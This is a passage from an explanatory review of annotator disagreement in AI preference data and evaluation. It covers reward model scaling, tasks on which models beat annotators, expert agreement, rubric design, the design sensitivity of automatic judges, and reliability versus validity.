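| Adversarial: spotting false, incomplete or off-topic answers in fluent text | The flaw that someone deliberately put in | Loss fell at every model size |
| Objective: code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions | A check against a known answer | Loss fell on every test for the 72-billion model, on some for the 7-billion model, and on none for the smallest |
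| Subjective: which response is better overall | The preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No steady fall at any size |

Disagreement would produce this result if the subjective labels were close to unpredictable. A model that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of 0.693. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, the lowest possible average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

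so even perfect knowledge of people's preferences would hardly lower it. On pairs that divide people 95 to 5, the loss can fall to 0.20. Wang and colleagues mention noisy annotations as one possible cause of the flat curves, along with conflicts between what StackExchange voters reward and what the test labels reward.

They examined one such conflict, over style. They fitted a formula that predicts the label from both the reward model's score gap $D$ and the differences $Z_s$ in four style features (length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages):

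$$R = \alpha D + \sum_s \beta_s Z_s$$

If annotators favour long answers and the reward model does not, the $\beta$ terms absorb the difference, and the rest of the comparison depends on content. With this control, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on the chatbot users' preferences, an advantage that had not been visible before. The loss still did not fall as the training data grew, so style can explain why increasing model size had seemed not to help on that test, but not why adding data did not help.

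Training gradually made the models less dependent on length. Early on, accuracy on held-out StackExchange pairs was 82 percent when voters had preferred the longer answer but only 57 percent when they had preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy kept rising on pairs where the shorter answer had won and stayed roughly constant on the rest. As a model learns to rate short answers more highly, it will lose points on any test whose graders favor long ones.

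Two further tests show how much the grading criteria matter. Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt and had language models grade the chosen responses. Graders for Arena Hard are instructed to value conciseness, while those for Alpaca Eval are instructed only to choose the output that people would prefer. On Arena Hard, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, it peaked at 0.6 million. No humans graded either test, so disagreement among human graders cannot explain the difference.

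Style does not easily explain the results on HelpSteer2. Its annotators followed detailed guidelines, and controlling for style hardly changed the results, yet the loss on it was flat too. Disagreement could still explain that flat curve, since Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 24 percent of HelpSteer2's pairs. But it cannot be the main reason for the flat curve on the third subjective test, where GPT-4 supplied the labels and people only verified them. A mismatch between StackExchange voters and the people or models that labeled each test could explain all three curves, although Wang and colleagues did not test this directly.

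Wang and colleagues then trained the models further on ordinary preference datasets. A selection of the results for the 72-billion model, after training on the largest of these datasets and with the control for style:

| Test | Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | Known answers | 63.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Automatic checks | 65.4% |
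| Preferences of chatbot users | People | 68.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Known answers | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 80.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | Known answers | 83.0% |

The reward model did worse on GPQA than on human preferences, even though GPQA's labels don't depend on annotators' opinions. If annotator disagreement determined how the tasks ranked, performance would be lowest on human preferences. GPQA's questions are hard, and a reward model that can't determine the answer can't reliably identify the correct response.

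Accuracy on chatbot users' preferences also depended on the data used for this further training. Without the StackExchange stage, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 64.8 percent after training on HelpSteer2 and 68.1 percent after training on the largest dataset. With that stage, it scored 66.7 and 68.9 percent. The ceiling must be at least 68.9 percent, so the lower scores had room to improve. The model had also learned something useful about human preferences from the StackExchange votes, even though its loss on them had been flat.

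### Tasks on which models beat the annotators

If annotator disagreement limits model performance, models should do worst where annotators agree least. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, found cases of the opposite. They tested 13 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. People did the same tasks on the same items, and the researchers scored both against the existing labels of 16 datasets. People averaged 77.6 out of 100, behind three of the models, the best of which averaged 80.1.

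When two annotators named the emotion in short texts, they reached a kappa of 0.39, and people matched only 45.8 percent of the labels. When two annotators grouped scientific papers by topic, their groupings were no more alike than random ones, and people scored 49.2. On English texts, 4 of the 13 models did better than people at classification, and 6 did at grouping. The best model averaged 87.1 on the four English classification datasets, against 70.3 for people, and the best on the four English grouping datasets averaged 85.1, against 67.4.

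This is possible because the labels did not come from the two annotators. The original labels may follow regular patterns that a model can learn from similar data, even if newcomers to the task find them arbitrary. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the apparently superhuman scores. They also gave nine general language models, including GPT-5, the same instructions as the people. On the tasks other than grouping, the models averaged 76.1 percent and people 81.2 percent, so the instructions alone evidently did not give models an advantage.

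Learned habits do not fully explain the models' higher scores, because models also did better than people on a task with high agreement. When annotators ranked documents by relevance to a query in English, they agreed with correlations between 0.64 and 0.85. People scored 87.2 on this task, and the best model scored 96.4. But people beat every model at classifying sentiment in Arabic (95.0 against 77.5), Russian (92.5 against 81.2) and Norwegian (85.0 against 75.0). El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to cultural knowledge that the models lack.

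These comparisons are rough. Each task had between 20 and 50 items, so a score such as 45.8 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction. The English tasks had two annotators, but the Arabic, Russian and Norwegian tasks had only one, so agreement on those can't be measured. All the annotators were men between 20 and 35 with experience in language technology. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally score lower on tasks where annotators agree less.

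### Models and experts on professional work

JUDGE-BENCH, a 2024 study of language models as judges on 20 evaluation tasks, also found that how well the models matched people varied widely between datasets. Studies of expert work can help show whether disagreement explains this variation, because several report how often the experts agreed with one another on the same kind of item.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, each based on real work by an experienced professional. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only five points below human agreement.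 However, a grader could agree with an expert more often than another expert does. Ignoring ties, 71 percent agreement between experts implies that the highest rate a grader could reach is between 71 and 82 percent, so this grader could be as much as 16 points short.

Models fall further behind people on *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Researchers agreed with members of another pair about 53 percent of the time before discussion, and 68 percent of the time on preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

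For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that a researcher would match 77 percent of the labels. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the rate was 83 percent. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent. Almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

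Noise in the labels does not explain the gap between Fable 5's 60 percent and the researchers' 77 percent, because both were scored against the same labels. Random noise also cannot push accuracy well below 50 percent; that would take a consistent preference for the wrong proposals. Fable 5 may show such a preference on part of the test. It was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that compared proposals for different prompts. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs behind its 60 percent score, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same prompt, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it.

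The evidence is thin, however. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, so even a score of 60 percent is not far above what guessing could produce. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computation and no web search. Relaxing these limits might raise human agreement, the model's score, or both.

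In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and two automatic judges labelled whether answers to scientific questions stated particular claims. Experts agreed more with the judges than with each other. Kappa averaged 0.48 between two experts, 0.59 between an expert and one judge, and 0.55 between an expert and the other judge. The researchers do not take this as evidence that the judges are better than the experts. Under a rule they had set in advance, the experts' agreement with each other was too low to draw any conclusion about a judge's adequacy.

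The three studies are easier to compare after correcting for chance. The first two rows assume that each of two options was equally likely to win:

| Judgement | Two experts | Model and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Better research proposal (Baig and colleagues) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Better piece of professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Whether an answer states a claim (*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*) | 0.48 | 0.55–0.59 |

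The experts agreed to a similar extent on all three tasks, but the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.20 to almost 0.60. The models did worst on the task where the experts agreed most. Three tasks are too few to establish a trend, and Baig and colleagues had selected their pairs for agreement. But something other than the level of expert disagreement must explain most of the differences between the models' results.

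Sometimes the data needed for such a comparison are missing. *Before the Action* (2026) ranks 16 models by how well they generate hypotheses, once using an automatic judge and once using 1,500 expert comparisons. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 in financial analysis but only 0.53 in biomedical science, a difference the researchers decline to explain. The missing data are the rates of agreement between experts within each field, which would show whether the biomedical experts were harder to predict.

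### Other explanations and how to test them

At least four other things could make a model do badly on a task that also divides annotators:

| Explanation | Test that separates it from disagreement |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Compare its score with the ceiling, and check its errors on items where many annotators agree |
| Developers could reward only checkable answers in training | Compare tasks with equal agreement, some with automatic checks and some without, or add a reward and keep the test labels |
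| The graders or the model favour a certain style | Control for length and formatting, or edit the responses to match |
| The model learned from people with different preferences | Have both groups label the same items, and score the model against each |

Poor performance is most clearly due to the model's lack of skill when the model fails by a standard that the graders share. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two lead its index of model capabilities. Grading against one organisation's standard leaves less room for differences in taste, but the grader still has to use their own judgement.

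The effect of training rewards is harder to separate from that of disagreement. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now use rules to reward correct answers in mathematics and code, but still need reward models where nobody can write an accurate rule. Annotators also tend to agree on tasks where an accurate rule exists. A model may therefore be better at algebra than at giving advice because it had better feedback on algebra, even if disagreement about advice does not tightly limit its score.

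In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 49 models in conversations about loneliness, grief and similar problems. They scored nine qualities from 1 to 10, including whether the model withheld advice when appropriate. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this quality than its predecessor GPT-4.1, while the average over all nine fell by only 0.32. Telling GPT-5 to listen and not solve the problem raised its score on this quality by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level.

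The model could evidently hold back advice but did not do so by default. Neither a lack of skill nor disagreement among graders would explain such a large recovery from one instruction. The recovery fits the idea that training had rewarded solving problems, but Huang and colleagues could not confirm this without access to GPT-5's training. Language models did the scoring, and their agreement with people on similar conversations was weak, so people might not see the same drop or recovery.

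Differences in preference between groups can look like a lack of skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measured how often language models' proposals matched the problems and methods that human researchers later chose. A model could score badly just because it preferred good ideas that those researchers did not pursue. To test this, the study had experts rate unmatched AI proposals and human papers without knowing which came from a model. The experts judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so different preferences do not fully explain the low match rate. However, the experts may share some preferences with the human authors, since both come from the same research community.

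### A gap that remains below the ceiling

The most direct way to separate disagreement from the other explanations is to estimate the ceiling for several qualities of the same items. *Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for this. It compares models' predictions of how people would rate the emotions that pictures evoke with people's average ratings. The pictures include 480 AI-generated images, with 50 to 70 raters each, and 692 from the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), with 60 raters each.

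Nowicki and colleagues estimated the reliability of the average human ratings. For one set of pictures, they did this by correlating the averages from two halves of the raters. For arousal, meaning how stirred up a picture makes people feel, reliability was 0.69 for the AI-generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model on average, had a correlation of 0.39 with people's ratings. The researchers treat reliability as the ceiling for this correlation and conclude that the model reached 56 percent of it on the AI-generated pictures and 68 percent on IAPS.

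The true ceiling is higher, at about the square root of the reliability, as for other averaged ratings. A selection of the results:

| Quality and picture set | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Gemini 3 Flash | Best of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Excitement, AI-generated | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Arousal, AI-generated | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
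| Surprise, IAPS | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Arousal, IAPS | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On arousal in the AI-generated pictures, Gemini 3 Flash reached less than half of the 0.83 ceiling. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.56, so part of the gap is specific to Gemini 3 Flash. But every model stayed far below the ceiling. Disagreement is an even less likely explanation for the surprise results, because people's average ratings were highly reliable and still no model came near them.

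Agreement among people is still a good guide to which qualities are difficult for the models. Across all 18 qualities of the AI-generated pictures, the reliability of people's ratings and the models' average performance have a rank correlation of about 0.8. The ceilings cannot produce this pattern, because all of them except the one for arousal lie between about 0.93 and 0.99, while the models' average correlations range from 0.63 to 0.96. Something else must make the same qualities hard for models and, to a lesser degree, make people's ratings of them less reliable.

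Missing context is one possible explanation for uneven performance. Nowicki and colleagues argue that a picture usually shows what is disgusting or frightening about a scene, whereas surprise depends on what the viewer expected. They gave two models information about individual raters, such as age, country and mood, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and demographic information alone often made predictions worse. This weakens the case that a mismatch between groups explains the unevenness, though the researchers regard the experiment as a pilot.

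The choice of pictures may also explain the gap between the models and the ceiling on arousal. If most of the pictures are about equally arousing, people's ratings will be unreliable and the models will correlate weakly with them. Researchers could test this by adding pictures that range from very calm to very arousing. If the models then came much closer to the ceiling, the original choice of pictures would explain most of the gap. Otherwise, the models are probably missing something that people perceive.

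## Instructions, rubrics and answer formats that change agreement

Developers can affect how much annotators agree by rewriting the instructions, changing the answer format, giving annotators more information or hiring different people. Some of these changes raise agreement a great deal, but higher agreement is an improvement only if the labels should follow a single standard.

### One standard or each annotator's own view

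*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Under prescriptive instructions, annotators apply one set standard whether or not they agree with it, while under descriptive ones they give their own view. For the necklace question, a prescriptive instruction might be to prefer the answer with fewer than 100 words unless the user asks for detail, and a descriptive one might be to pick the answer you would rather receive.

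To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
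| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines raised agreement by about 20 points. The short definition did not raise it, and annotators given only that definition disagreed on much the same tweets as those who gave their personal views. People seem to fall back on their own standard when the one they have to apply isn't spelled out. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives 0.67, 0.68 and 0.71 for the three groups. The rarer label therefore had a similar share in each, so label frequencies do not explain the rise in kappa.

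Agreement is a sensible goal when instructions are prescriptive. If two annotators label the same tweet differently, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines do not settle the case, and either way the developer has something to fix. With descriptive instructions, the same disagreement may be what the developer wanted to find out. Dismissing annotators who often dissent would raise kappa but remove opinions the survey was meant to record.

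Descriptive labels still contain mistakes, and these are harder to find because no guideline defines the correct label. Descriptive labeling also needs many more annotators. With 100 people per item, an estimate that 60 percent prefer the short necklace answer has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With five people, the margin is more than 40 points. Röttger and colleagues mention a toxicity study with 641 annotators that covered only 15 texts.

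Prescriptive labelling has different drawbacks. Somebody has to decide whose view becomes the standard, and people who hold another view may never get to express it. The guidelines can also become very long, like the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators used. Röttger and colleagues accept that no set of guidelines covers every case.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, which is one way to find gaps in the guidelines. If two annotators disagree, the record shows whether they relied on different guidelines or drew different conclusions from the same one. Most projects lose this information because they keep only the label.

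Röttger and colleagues are most critical of datasets that neither apply a consistent standard nor usably record annotators' differing opinions. This happens when the instructions are too vague to impose a standard and the developer keeps only one label per item. A lot of preference data probably fits this description, since an instruction like "pick the more helpful response" leaves annotators to decide what counts as helpful.

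### Ratings against paired choices

Developers usually train reward models on paired choices, partly because they expect people to compare two responses more reliably than they rate one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Their 33 annotators were computer science students who had an hour of training. In one round, the students rated each response from 1 to 5. In another, they saw both responses and said which was better and by how much, or that they had no preference. Each item had two annotators, who labelled it in both formats.

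Dsouza and Kovatchev also turned the ratings into preferences, so that they could compare the two formats directly:

| Agreement between two annotators | Ratings | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the response, or size of the preference (weighted kappa) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Same preference, or at least one had none | 86% | 81% |
| Preference (weighted kappa) | 0.38 | 0.40 |

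Neither format has a clear advantage. This makes sense for the preferences, because an annotator's general strictness cancels out between the two ratings.

The preference implied by students' ratings matched their direct choice only 60 percent of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats measure related but different things. No student repeated either format, though, so part of the mismatch could be ordinary inconsistency. In the study of personalised answers, the ChatGPT users repeated only 68 percent of their choices even when the format stayed the same.

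The items that divided the students also changed with the format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they infer that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. This is weak evidence, because with only two annotators per item, an item can appear clear in one format and ambiguous in the other by chance. Chance alone would produce an overlap of a little over 0.1, so some items were probably divisive in both formats.

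Adding ratings to paired choices barely changed agreement in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44 for the paired choices alone and 0.45 after they added preferences calculated from the ratings. Dropping the ambiguous items raised weighted kappa to 0.70 or more, but removing disagreements raises agreement regardless of why the annotators disagreed.

### Rubrics and narrower criteria

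A rubric's author sets how much brevity counts compared with coverage, so the annotators who grade with it don't have to agree on that. They can still disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, as the HealthBench physicians did in more than a fifth of cases.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) measured physician agreement again in *JHealthBench-L*, which adapts 79 HealthBench consultations to the Japanese health system. A language model drafted the changes and a specialist revised them. Two other physicians then reviewed every criterion and judged whether a model's response met it. On the 911 criteria that had the same text for both physicians, they agreed 75.6 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.512. About half of all verdicts were "met", so skewed label frequencies do not explain the modest kappa.

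The same physicians both approved 93.6 percent of the criteria without changes. People can evidently accept the wording of a criterion and still apply it differently to the same response. No physicians graded the responses without a rubric, so the study measured the disagreement that remained with a rubric, but not how much the rubric had reduced it.

A rubric can also move disagreement from graders to the people who write the criteria. In one HealthBench consultation, a breastfeeding user who takes an antidepressant for postpartum depression asks how to time the dose to feel less groggy. The rubric combined criteria from several physicians. One criterion gave 7 points for suggesting that the user could split or skip a dose, and another deducted 10 points for recommending such changes without first advising the user to talk to their psychiatrist. A response could meet both criteria, and two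 graders could agree that it did without anyone noticing that the physicians had disagreed about the medicine. The Japanese team resolved the conflict by changing the 7 points to −10.

More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected during quality control came from the original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for telling a user what to do until the ambulance arrived, and another ended mid-sentence.

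Narrower questions make it easier to find out where people disagree. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted sentences from commercial documents by the main reason each gave for buying something: performance and cost, user experience and brand, or safety and legal obligations. When the experts kept disagreeing, each category was split into three yes-or-no questions. Annotators still disagreed, but mostly on a few of the nine questions.

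The answers also showed a flaw in the original task, which let annotators choose only one category per sentence. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. For example, a claim that a machine cuts energy bills and meets new safety rules belongs in two categories, so annotators could agree on one only by sharing an arbitrary preference. Letting them choose both would remove this disagreement even though their opinions stayed the same.

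Rair and colleagues left out the sentences on which no annotator had answered "yes", so that shared "no" answers would not inflate agreement on questions that rarely apply. This would also help with rubrics, where many criteria describe rare mistakes.

### Discussion, context and expertise

Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the cause of a disagreement before choosing a remedy. Careless annotators need feedback or retraining, unclear instructions need rewriting, and items with too little information should be expanded or left out. The wrong remedy can be unfair as well as useless. According to research they cite, some managers treat all low agreement as annotator error and refuse to pay large numbers of annotators, even though the task was the likelier cause. Harvey and colleagues also suggest better instructions for disagreement caused by subjectivity. This works only in the prescriptive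 sense, because the developer no longer asks for the annotators' opinions, which still differ.

Discussion can raise agreement sharply, as it did for OpenAI's researchers, who agreed about 95 percent of the time after discussing their summary comparisons. But it takes two people's time for each item, and their labels are no longer independent, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a third annotator would choose. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend holding the discussion before the real labeling starts. Annotators do practice rounds and ask questions, and the researchers run a small pilot to see whether the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes, unclear rules or personal judgement. The annotators can then label the real items separately.

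Adding context should reduce disputes where the prompt leaves something out. Disputes were about twice as common on HealthBench prompts with missing context as on the others. If supplying the context lowered the dispute rate on those prompts to the rate on prompts without any uncertainty, total disputes in that sample would fall by about 30 percent. This estimate is optimistic, since the missing context may not have caused the whole difference.

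However, a label collected with context holds only for that context. Annotators who learn that the necklace buyer is standing in the shop will probably favour the 53-word answer, but their labels don't show which answer is better for the many users who type the same question without explaining their situation. An easier step, which Harvey and colleagues suggest, is to let annotators mark an item as impossible to judge. This separates missing information from vague instructions and prevents guesses from being recorded as preferences.

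Experts are expensive, and hiring them does not guarantee agreement. The Japanese physicians' 75.6 percent agreement falls within the 73 to 77 percent range that OpenAI's annotators reached on overall preferences, although the two groups judged very different things. Hisada and colleagues budgeted 60 minutes of physicians' time per consultation, or about 80 hours in total, and paid about 860,000 yen, or about 11,000 yen per consultation.

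This money mainly pays for knowledge. In a pilot consultation about cough syrup, replacing the foreign product's name with a Japanese one would have made the rubric penalise a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Lay annotators might have agreed perfectly on that criterion without noticing the problem.

### Automatic judges as annotators

An automatic verdict costs far less than a human one. The cheapest commercial judge that Hisada and colleagues tested cost less than a tenth of a US cent per criterion. Automatic judges are also more consistent than people when they label the same item again, but their labels can change with how a developer sets up the task.

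Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, using 12 task designs with the same definitions. The designs differed in whether the models answered the two questions together and in which order, whether they saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether they also had to state their confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times in each design.

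The median kappa was 0.91 between runs with nothing changed, 0.76 between runs where only the design changed, and 0.54 between the models and the majority of human annotators. Noise in the human majority accounts for part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.54.

The share of the same tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and the design. For offensive language, the usual formula for a sample of 3,000 tweets gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Including the variation from runs, designs and models raises it to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets with one model and one design would not reduce this extra uncertainty.

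A developer could not apply a standard correction, because batching raised the share of tweets labeled hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. Asking models for their confidence also changed the labels, raising the average share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. The stated confidence predicted fairly well whether a model would repeat its own label, but was off by 16 to 22 points on average when used to predict whether an individual person would agree.

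Human annotators are sensitive to task design too. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings of the same tweets, collected with five versions of the form. The share of tweets rated offensive had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across the five versions, compared with 4.6 points for the models across the designs that did not ask for confidence. For hate speech, the figures were 2.7 and 5.1. The comparison is rough because people and models did not get the same versions. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7, so testing that design on people would not have predicted its effect on models.

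Different models also tend to agree with one another more than people do. Dsouza and Kovatchev had eight small models label their 720 items, counting the response that was more predictable to each model as its preference. The pairs of models they compared had weighted kappas of 0.75 or higher, compared with 0.43 for the students. Disagreement among the models was only weakly correlated with disagreement among the people, at about 0.1. In the political science study, crowd workers and models did tend to disagree on the same texts, but those models followed written instructions, which Dsouza and Kovatchev's method does not use.

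If models share their mistakes, adding more of them to a panel will not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this against the 100 human labels per item in ChaosNLI. Let $h_{jk}$ be the share of people who gave item $j$ the label $k$, and $p_{jk}$ the share of the 32 judges who did. A panel of $m$ people drawn at random would miss the true shares by an average squared distance of $J/m$, so the panel of judges is worth

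$$\nu = \frac{J}{E}, \qquad J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \Big(1 - \sum_k h_{jk}^2\Big), \qquad E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \sum_k (p_{jk} - h_{jk})^2$$

people. Take an item that divides people 60 to 40. Here $J = 1 - 0.36 - 0.16 = 0.48$. If all 32 judges choose the more popular label, $E = 0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$, so the panel is worth 1.5 people. Thirty-two identical judges would be worth no more than one of them.

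| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | Choosing between two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the label shares (number of people) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Diversity of the judges' errors (number of people) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Independent votes, counting only right or wrong | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The diversity measure gives higher figures because it counts how much the judges' errors vary, not how large they are. Using the error measure, Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people. A different panel of 32, which labelled comments as toxic or not, was equivalent to 1.5 people.

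In the 60–40 example, the panel chooses the majority label correctly but counts as only 1.5 people because its answers don't reflect the other 40 percent. These figures therefore do not mean that three people would choose the majority label as accurately as 32 judges. Each judge gave one answer per item, so the panel could reproduce a split only if its members disagreed. A low value is a warning for developers who want soft labels, or who take a unanimous panel as proof that people would be unanimous too.

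The choice of judges matters more than their number. In panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. With the best replacements, the panels' diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Automatic judges can also appear to outperform experts when the two are scored against different references. All nine judges that Hisada and colleagues tested agreed with the final verdicts more than two physicians agreed with each other. The best, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.85 on a measure close to plain accuracy, against 0.76 between the physicians. But the final verdicts had settled the physicians' disagreements, and the physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90 against those verdicts. That second comparison favours the physicians, because their own votes helped to determine the verdicts,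 so the best judge's true standing is probably somewhere between what the two comparisons suggest.

### Consistency and validity

Suppose a developer tells annotators to prefer the longer answer. They can count the words, so they will agree on every pair that differs in length and kappa will be 1. But the labels will be a poor measure of helpfulness. Borrowing terms from measurement theory, Harvey and colleagues call labels reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Low reliability limits validity, because random variation does not track anything, but reliable labels can still measure the wrong thing.

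Efforts to raise agreement can produce categories that group unlike things together. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by type of violence. They concentrated on high agreement and achieved it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would make.

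Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had knowingly made such a trade. Her team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, and annotators could not agree on how to count them when speakers interrupted one another. The team decided to label longer stretches of text, expecting this to raise agreement. Three references in one exchange to a woman wanting sex then counted as one, although hearing the claim repeatedly may well affect a listener more.

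A rubric can have the same fault. One HealthBench consultation about chest pain came from Brazil, and a plain translation into Japanese still required the response to give Brazilian emergency numbers. Any two graders would agree that a response telling the user to dial 119, the Japanese number, did not meet this criterion. None of 54 responses from 18 models met it, but 48 did after the physicians adapted it. Across all the consultations, the models' ranking stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.82), so a stable ranking does not prove that the individual verdicts were valid.

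Another way to check a rubric is to use it to score good practitioners. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers. The answers met 34 percent of the criteria on average, while 11 language models met between 40 and 52 percent on the full set. An automatic judge graded the models, so the gap between them and the physicians is uncertain. Either the physicians left out things that patients need, or the criteria reward a thoroughness that practising doctors do not consider necessary, and measuring agreement between graders would not show which.

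To test validity, a developer needs evidence from outside the labelling. A simple test is to check whether something irrelevant predicts the labels. If word count predicts them perfectly, the labels measure length. More directly, the developer could show both necklace answers to people who are really choosing a gift and ask them afterwards which one helped. If 60 percent chose the short answer, annotators with the length rule would still agree on every label, but their labels would be wrong for 60 percent of the buyers.
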